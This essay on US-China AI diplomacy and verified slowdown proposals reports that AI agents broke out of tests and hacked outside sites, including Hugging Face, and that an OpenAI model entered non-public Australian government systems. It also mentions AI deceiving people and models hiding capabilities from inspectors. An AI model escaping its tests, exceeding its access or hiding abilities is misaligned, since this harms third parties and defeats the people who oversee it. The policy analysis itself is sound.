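Some of these lines are easier to test than others. Experiments can show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone, and Britain's AI Security Institute already runs similar ones, but whether an AI has gained power "unduly" is a matter of opinion. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 came close to the fourth line, though they did little damage. The first line allows AI to help build its successors as long as people approve each step, so it would not by itself slow a company whose managers approved everything.

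At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants said each country should have an authority to respond to AI emergencies and coordinate with its counterparts abroad. Governments would agree on minimum preparations, including registering models and reporting incidents. A developer whose model passed a warning threshold would have to show, with high confidence, that the model would not cross a red line. The group also called for independent funding to develop ways for governments to verify the claims of companies and of each other.

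In July 2025, a group that again included Hinton and Yao met in Shanghai. By then, researchers had more evidence of AI systems deceiving people, and the signers focused on keeping such systems under human control. They called on governments to require safety assurances from developers, set red lines that outsiders could verify, and fund research into systems that are safe by design.

No chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed any of these four statements, but Zhang Peng, chief executive of the leading Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines. His company, now called Z.ai, later made the open-weight model GLM-5.2. His signature did not bind the company. The signers also did not solve the problem that nobody can shut down an open model, such as Z.ai's, once thousands of people have downloaded it.

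Company heads might have had good reasons to stay away. Scientists can speak more freely when no one in the room has a product to sell, and an American executive who agreed on limits with a Chinese rival could face legal trouble under competition law. But the heads of the three American companies could have endorsed the red lines afterward nearly as easily as they had all signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Some of the same Chinese scientists signed that warning too.

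### Company staff in Geneva and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. A private mediation organization, the Shaikh Group, arranged the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them.

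The participants discussed the risks of AI, technical cooperation and spending on safety research. According to the newspaper, some of their policy ideas fed into discussions around a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023 and the British summit that November. The participants published no text, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas.

The Geneva meetings show that OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to look for common ground with China while their leaders were calling, or would soon call, for an American lead. But the effort was fairly small, and the large Chinese AI companies did not take part, so the Americans were not talking to the developers whose progress worried them most.

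An older dialogue, on AI and national security, concentrates on war. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held it since October 2019. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. In 2020, they published a pair of essays on reducing the military risks of AI. The essays discussed, among other subjects, which targets AI weapons should never attack and how much control people should keep over them.

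In 2024, after five years of meetings, the two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms. Such a glossary may be useful to the two governments, which later announced a new dialogue but used different names for its subject.

### The first government talks, in 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later became Anthropic's head of national security, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of North American affairs at the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation.

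The American and Chinese governments issued no joint statement after their talks. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's technology companies. The two governments did not hold another round of talks while Biden was president.

Anthropic's doubts about Beijing therefore rest partly on experience, since its main witness to Congress on China had taken part in talks with Chinese negotiators. When Amodei told Jordan Schneider in early 2025 that an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in AI safety, he may have had this meeting in mind. But one day of talks, with complaints on both sides, is weak evidence of what China would accept in a serious negotiation. The meeting also took place before AI agents had broken out of their tests and hacked outside websites.

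Biden and Xi met in Peru on November 16, 2024, and both governments announced that they had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders also agreed that their armed forces should develop AI prudently and responsibly.

This was the first limit on AI that the two presidents had endorsed together. They gave up very little, since the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022 and there was no sign that China planned to let a computer launch its missiles. The presidents did not arrange inspections. They also did not address AI systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. Such systems could mislead a human who formally makes the decision.

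### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. They discussed AI only lightly, and neither government's public summary explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The presidents also agreed to launch talks between their governments, the Washington Examiner later reported in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first AI talks under the Trump administration. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

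A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, wrote that Chinese officials feared American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. This gave China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The contributor also expected China to speed up its work on AI agents, because it saw a chance to leap ahead.

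Before the September talks, the Americans suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes. China's state television set two conditions. The talks had to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States had to prove that any rules would bind its own companies. The broadcaster named Anthropic as a company that Washington should investigate first. The Chinese side also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

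The Center for American Progress urged American officials to ask China directly whether it was open to pacing. It suggested starting with a technical briefing on the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and letting the Chinese side ask questions. This is sensible advice, because Chinese officials have more reason to believe a detailed account of an American failure than a general American warning.

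Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20 for talks mainly about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussions in one sentence. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results. AI is the seventh item, between cooperation against drugs and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. It has three parts:

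- The countries would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits.
- The next round would follow in November 2026.
- They would establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its sentence on the dialogue, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), is almost the same as the Chinese one, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on the text. But it has "SI" where the Chinese has "AI". SI stands for "super intelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability, though the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use this term, but China's foreign ministry did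 not use it.

The Chinese ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because the groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Neither the Chinese list nor the American passage on the dialogue mentions slowing down, testing models before release, red lines or inspections. On September 24, while Xi was in Washington, a group of AI governance experts called for limits on self-improving AI, in CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The results did not mention such limits either.

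Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, by contrast, said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). An American who wants a decisive lead in AI could hardly accept that definition, and Beijing would probably apply it to export controls.

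### What an alert would have to do

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese power companies, it would look to Beijing like an attack by the US government. A prompt call from Washington to explain what had happened and how to block the agents might prevent retaliation.

Such a call could help only if the company noticed the escape and told its government quickly. Officials would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, even though reporting it would reveal an embarrassing failure and perhaps a secret capability. The Chinese official who answered would also have to believe them, although a government could launch a deliberate attack and blame it on a runaway AI.

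The two governments had not explained publicly how any of this would work. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published just before the Shenzhen summit, they had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

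A smaller incident shows why the threshold for reporting matters. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have thought the incident too minor to report, while Chinese officials who discovered it might have called it espionage.

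The channel could make a later slowdown easier to negotiate, though it does not itself slow anyone down. Amodei has said that compelling evidence of a danger to every country might change Beijing's attitude. Regular alerts would give both governments a shared record of accidents, which neither could easily dismiss as the other's propaganda. To build that record, the governments would have to report near misses as well as disasters. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

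### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

In New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed the plan for a direct alert channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

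This went further than the September texts because it included safety testing. If each side learned how the other tests for dangerous abilities, they would find it easier to agree later on which models should not be released. But Bessent announced no commitment to slow development. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

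Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's security risks and keep the technology "always under human control". Trump said at the leaders' summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

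The main result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in several ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

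These rules would be very different. The first would cover a single drone choosing a single target. Under the last, a general could order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons, because a person who presses a button on a computer's advice is involved in the decision but may not control it. But the Shenzhen understanding covers ordinary weapons, which armies are much more likely to use than nuclear ones.

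The Chinese summary of Xi's remarks does not mention military decisions. The title *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) is more definite than the evidence, since, according to the article's own headline, neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing publishes its own version, the reported agreement is best understood as an American account of a conversation.

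Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those on remote access. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disagreements over AI chips and export controls were unresolved after the meeting. Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and competition. He told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

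The two governments also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The announced results of the 2026 meetings include neither an American request to slow down nor a Chinese refusal. Officials may have raised the subject privately, but it is unclear from the public record whether China would refuse to pause, as Bessent claims, or agree. Xi can call for safety and global cooperation without giving anything up as long as Trump rejects global rules, and nobody has publicly asked Xi to hold back a Chinese company in return for American restraint.

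### Whether expert ideas reached the governments

Some of what the governments agreed in 2026 resembles what experts had proposed. The table compares the two.

| Expert proposal | Official result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coordination between governments in AI emergencies (IDAIS, Venice, 2024); an "AI red phone" (Center for American Progress, September 2026) | Agreement to set up an incident channel, with no public threshold or procedure |
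| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" (Center for American Progress, taking up a condition of Chinese state television) | None announced |
| A regular working group on pacing (Center for American Progress) | A dialogue on "risks and benefits", with no mention of pacing |
| Safety assurances from developers before release (IDAIS, Shanghai, 2025) | Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices; no requirement announced |
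| No self-improvement without human approval (IDAIS, Beijing, 2024) | None announced |
| Open publication of research on controlling AI (Center for American Progress) | None announced |
| A joint presidential statement on loss of control (Center for American Progress) | None announced; Xi spoke generally of human control |

The governments took up the proposals that limited them least. An alert channel lets each country build whatever it likes, while a rule against unapproved self-improvement would restrict the most valuable research that AI companies do.

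A resemblance also does not prove that the experts had any influence. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, so officials could have thought of one for AI without the conference in Venice. Stan reports that the Americans proposed the alert system at the talks before Xi's visit, and that Bessent focused on it there. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic two months earlier are enough to explain his interest.

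The promises of human control have other origins too. In 2021, the committee Xue Lan chaired published ethical guidelines for AI in China, which included the principle that AI should always remain under human control. Xi used nearly the same words in Shenzhen. The idea may well have reached the top of the Chinese government from experts, but they were the government's own advisers, and they published it two years before IDAIS existed. Xue could then bring it to the scientists' meeting in Beijing. The US Defense Department has required human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons since 2012. Trump and Xi may only have endorsed what both governments already claimed to do.

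Unofficial visitors can still reach senior Chinese officials. On October 23, Wang Yi met the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society and a former chairman of Brookings. Wang told them that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The meeting let Wang send a message to Americans, but it is unclear whether his visitors changed his mind about anything.

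Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had the best access to the official meetings of any company leader, but his interest was in selling chips in China. The Straits Times reports that he was at the summits in both Beijing and Washington.

Firm evidence that experts influenced governments would be a dated document, such as a government memorandum that uses a proposal from a Track II meeting, or later testimony from an official who used such a proposal. The proposal would also need to be specific enough that officials were unlikely to have thought of it themselves. The black boxes of 1962 meet this standard fairly well, because Khrushchev offered a particular device three months after scientists from both countries had recommended it. No comparable evidence is public for AI. At most, the record shows that experts made some ideas familiar before the governments needed them.

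The details of the incident channel, which are not yet settled, could provide a better test of the scientists' influence. If the two governments agreed to report any AI that copied itself without approval or deceived its developers about its abilities, they would be using the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists wrote in Beijing in 2024. A general promise to report "serious incidents" would not show that influence, because anyone could have suggested it.

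## What an agreement with verified limits would ask of each side

Neither government has publicly offered to hold back its own AI companies if the other does the same, but researchers outside government have worked out what such an offer could contain. One proposal would stop the development of more powerful AI, perhaps for decades. Another would let development continue under a ceiling that both countries raise together. A third is about how the United States could still get a deal, given the terms China would refuse.

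### A halt that could last for decades

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops work toward superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. Their draft treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses:

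- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², a developer needs no permission.

The ban would cover training runs far smaller than those behind today's best models. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the draft allows, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times as many. Companies could keep running models they have already trained.

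The number of operations used to train an AI system is a crude measure of its danger. Ideally, governments would judge each system by the evidence that it is safe, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training as a substitute because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for such judgments.

A fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

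The draft therefore also bans research on making general AI more capable or on defeating the treaty's checks. Scientists could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit other countries. Each government would also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would have to run nonstop for two to four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban.

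If a country broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the forbidden project. That threat might deter a small country. But disrupting a project in China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers, so the more believable penalty is that the other side would start racing again.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies might have the best models for a while, since they could keep using the ones they have, but their extra chips would no longer help them build better models. The agreement would also give up some of AI's benefits, hurt the industry and expose secrets to inspectors. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think a country that stopped alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

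They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Public opinion may be moving toward their view. An Associated Press-NORC poll, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), found in early October that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But many people who want AI to slow down would probably not support a halt of several decades.

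### A ceiling that both countries raise together

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about the next 14 years in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments pursue their own interests. Its announcement describes the story as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

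Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China first pause AI training temporarily. They then take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba resume training there, under a limit on model capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause again when AI systems reach the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on AI alignment.

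Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but not the trained models, because a secret project could use those. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects constant contact between hundreds of officials on each side, as in the American-Soviet alliance of the Second World War (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He pointed out that those allies did not trust each other either, since the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

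MIRI would wait as long as necessary, but the AI Futures Project worries about waiting too long because its researchers expect any treaty to collapse eventually. They also assume that China would hide some chips, and they expect hardware and algorithms to improve until a small group could train dangerous AI. They therefore want to use increasingly capable AI to help make progress on alignment while the treaty lasts.

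The penalty for breaking the deal would be the potential loss of new data centers. During a decade of cooperation, the countries might accumulate ten or 100 times as much compute, so a new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. To prevent this, China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country could move against the other's data centers, and the owner would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The rival could also hold a kill switch, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

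An American president would find it very hard to accept a Chinese kill switch on American data centers, but without one, a breakdown of the agreement would be more dangerous. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that the stored-up compute is "dry tinder" that developers could quickly redirect to forbidden research. The paper suggests limiting the growth of compute instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

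Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would watch and threaten each other, but hardly explains how they would decide what to allow. This is a serious gap, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree each time they raised the ceiling.

Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo himself estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

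### A threat that China could end by signing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" and use the threat to get a deal that slows both countries.

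In an earlier essay for Lawfare, the two wrote that a country that came second could face "annihilation" if it went to war with an opponent whose AI had given it complete military dominance. Chinese leaders who believe this would see a deal that preserved the American lead as a promise to remain defenseless.

Throttling presumably means holding back China's AI development, most obviously by restricting its access to chips. If so, the United States could punish cheating simply by restricting that access again, which would be much less dangerous than attacking a data center. But the penalty would lose force as China learned to make better chips, so it suits a deal of a few years better than one of several decades.

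China would also want a way to punish American cheating, and it may already have one. It controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and restricted their export in 2025, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. Each side could then hurt the other without using force. But neither could use its penalty without first detecting cheating, so this deal would need inspections, as the other two would.

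### How inspectors would check

All the practical verification methods depend on compute, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls one of the most promising things to check. Developers need thousands of expensive chips to train an advanced model, and only a few companies can make those chips, whereas an algorithm can be copied in seconds.

Inspectors would first count each country's chips by comparing its declaration with the sales records of chip designers and factories. They would then look for missing chips by studying power use, intelligence reports and whistleblower tips, and could demand to see a suspicious site. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers, which are hard to hide. The other 1% would be much harder to find, because sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up, and the records for Huawei's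 chips are in China.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that fairly simple methods are enough. Inspectors could work in data centers, examine the hardware and digital records, and question employees, much as they do at banks and nuclear power plants. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so a company would struggle to hide it from people in the building.

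Governments may not want a rival's inspectors that close to their best technology. Engineers are therefore developing a method that needs fewer people and exposes fewer secrets:

1. A device on the data center's cables records a digital fingerprint of the traffic.
2. The inspectors choose some of the traffic at random, so the operator cannot predict what they will check.
3. A trusted computer repeats the work that the operator says it was doing, using the model that the operator declared.
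4. If the data center was really answering customers' questions, the results will match. Hidden training would leave computing or traffic that the operator could not explain.

The method works better for checking inference, the use of a finished model, than for checking training. A contributor to the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until researchers have a good way to verify training.

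A complete pause would be the easiest agreement to verify, because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was training. A ceiling on capability that rises over time would be harder to verify, since inspectors would have to allow some training and then determine how capable the new model was, even if its developer had taught it to hide some of its abilities.

The equipment is not ready for a whole country. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Fides*, an open-source test of a similar system, reports that Amodo identified 17 engineering tasks and rated only four as active; six had not started and seven were not on track. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first equipment would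 cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

Governments could already exchange lists of data centers, compare sales records, station inspectors on site and interview staff. They could also audit how companies divide their compute between customers and research, as Lifland and colleagues propose for the United States. The United States and China could probably use these methods to verify a short pause in their largest data centers, if both tolerated the intrusion.

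Other promises would be much harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, finds workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, even under pessimistic assumptions. But it predicts severe political obstacles to inspecting AI in mobile devices such as weapons. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed human involvement in military decisions. By this standard, a promise on that subject would be among the hardest to verify, and a limit on giant training runs would be easier.

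### The comparison with nuclear arms control

The closest nuclear precedent is START, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. It limited each country to 6,000 nuclear warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side declared what it had, and the other sent inspectors to count.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists practiced verification by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This experiment helped later arms control agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The United States and China could similarly let each other's engineers monitor one data center for a month. They would not have to agree on any limits beforehand, and both would learn whether the monitoring equipment worked.

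But negotiators would have to keep revising limits on AI chips, because a chip becomes more useful whenever someone finds a better algorithm, while a warhead that inspectors counted in 1991 was still one warhead ten years later. The two nuclear arsenals were also roughly equal, which made equal limits fair to both sides, whereas the United States has about three times as many AI chips as China.

Kokotajlo points out another difference, which makes an AI agreement more attractive. Superintelligent AI could turn on the country that owns it, or a president could use it to become a dictator at home. Nuclear weapons pose little risk of either. Each country therefore has a reason to limit its own AI as well as its rival's.

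Chinese officials may not see Cold War arms control as an example to follow. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing at which an American mentioned how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart replied. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after it signed START, though the treaty did not cause the collapse.

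START and its successor lasted a little over 30 years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last treaty expired in 2026. An AI agreement that lasted as long would give Plan A plenty of time, but it might be too short for MIRI's proposal.

### Whether an agreement could leave the United States ahead

| Proposal | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | Future of the American lead |
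|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Better models from its extra compute | The chance to overtake; secrecy | American companies could not extend it |
| Plan A | Its lead; its companies' research secrets | A secret national project | Other countries catch up by design |
| Goldstein and Salib's exchange | Permanent first place | Development at full speed | It could last only for a time |
| The same percentage limits in both countries | Some speed | Some speed | It could continue |

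The last row applies the AI Futures Project's domestic proposal to both countries. Lifland and colleagues think their ideas for slowing American companies are also promising for an international agreement, though they would change some details. If both countries had to use 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, each would have 5% left for other work. That would be about 715,000 chips in the United States and 230,000 in China, based on CSIS's estimates for the end of 2025. The American advantage would still be about three to one.

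A limit of 10²⁴ operations, unlike a percentage, sets the same ceiling for everyone. A country with three times as many chips could serve more customers, but it could not train a larger model. Beijing may therefore care more about whether the limit is a percentage or an equal ceiling than about how strict it is.

An American negotiator would prefer percentages. If Goldstein and Salib are right, China would refuse them unless they were temporary. A compromise could begin with percentages and move to equal ceilings over several years. The United States would keep its lead while the two countries tested the inspections, and China would know when its disadvantage would end.

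Plan A also partly supports those who want an American lead first. Alexander writes that China would accept an "enforced tie" partly because it was losing. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 concludes that a treaty would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead. Amodei also thinks a lead helps in negotiations, but he wants democracies to stay ahead afterward, whereas Plan A would give up the lead in return for the deal.

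The American companies would lose the most from that trade. Plan A expects "strong opposition" from them and predicts that they will invent public-spirited reasons to justify it. That prediction makes it too easy for the plan's supporters to dismiss sincere objections. But an executive whose company would lose its secrets and its lead does have a conflict of interest.

### Export controls in a negotiation

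Chip controls can persuade China to accept limits only if the United States would lift them in return. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on chips "should not be up for negotiation". Amodei also wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China. Controls that Washington will never lift may protect the American lead, but it can't offer to lift them in exchange for limits.

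The Trump administration has been willing to bargain with the export controls, but in trade negotiations. When it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) objected that the United States got little in return and that China did not want the chips. According to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, Chinese companies following Beijing's guidance had still not completed their purchases by May 2026. American security requirements had also complicated the sales.

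Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls the shortage of chips the greatest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so Beijing's reluctance may not mean that chips give Washington little leverage. Beijing may want chips badly but not want to depend on a supply of older ones that Washington could cut off at any time. A lasting end to the restrictions would be worth more to Beijing than a few shipments.

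The controls can also make an agreement harder to verify. They encourage Chinese companies to smuggle American chips and to replace them with domestic ones, and American inspectors would find both harder to count than chips sold legally. The longer this continues, the less inspectors can learn from Nvidia's records. Strict enforcement would reduce the smuggling, and the tracking systems it requires would help inspectors verify an agreement.

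American controls can therefore be useful in a negotiation if Washington enforces them well and is willing to lift them. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* presented a choice between dealing with China and enforcing the controls robustly, but described a middle path as more likely. Combining weak enforcement with a limited willingness to deal would hurt bargaining, because Beijing would resent the controls without suffering much from them. Goldstein and Salib's exchange requires both robust enforcement and full willingness to make a deal.

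If Congress put the controls into law, as several bills that Amodei supports might do, Beijing would have more reason to believe that they will last, but a president could no longer promise to lift them. Congress could solve this by writing into the law what China would have to do to end the controls.

American AI companies also have a commercial reason to oppose lifting the controls. Albergotti (2025) reported in *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* that executives at leading companies feared their Chinese competitors would use H200s to build cheap data centers around the world.

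### Whether a deal could be worse than racing

Inspectors could miss enough chips for China to cheat. The AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China had 4.6 million chips and hid the other 1.5%, it would have 69,000 hidden chips. If those were as fast as H100s, a training run using all of them could exceed MIRI's limit within a day. The Chinese army could then train models above the limit while American companies obeyed it.

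Cheating might also be easier for China. American employees can talk to reporters, and American companies can sue their government. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret military project would risk prison. MIRI's research ban relies on interviews and whistleblowers, which would reveal more about the United States than about China.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any technology can solve these problems. Someone still has to trust the declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, who might also be spies. Inspections can reveal a broken promise, but they cannot give a country a reason to keep its promises after its leaders or relative power have changed.

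A failed deal could leave the United States worse off than no deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could use up the American lead and the public's patience, while the world accumulated more compute that would make a later race faster. Its author still thinks that even a simple slowdown would probably be better than nothing.

The usual answer to the fear of cheating is that a race allows far more of the same behavior. In a race, China can use all 4.6 million of its chips for any purpose, and the United States has no right to inspect them. A secret project is especially dangerous only if it could overtake American companies before Washington noticed and let them resume development. With 14.3 million chips, the United States would have about 200 for every one that China had hidden. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a hidden project would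 need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. China could not easily use ordinary devices in place of AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

This answer works better for Plan A than for the halt in MIRI's treaty. The legal projects keep improving under Plan A, so a cheater with few chips falls further behind. MIRI's treaty stops their progress, which gives a cheater decades to catch up.

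A much more efficient algorithm would endanger both plans. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run superintelligent AI without the other knowing. MIRI would ban the research to try to prevent the discovery. Plan A would make companies publish their research so that everyone could see a dangerous discovery coming, but a cheater could read that research too. Secrecy and openness both have a serious weakness here, and neither group has shown that its own approach is safer.

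Critics also fear that a deal would strengthen authoritarian government. Under equal limits, China's army and police would have AI as good as anyone's, and MIRI's treaty would have governments monitor researchers and data centers. Scher and colleagues reply that the race is more dangerous to freedom, because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. They would limit the new government powers to narrow purposes and make their use more transparent.

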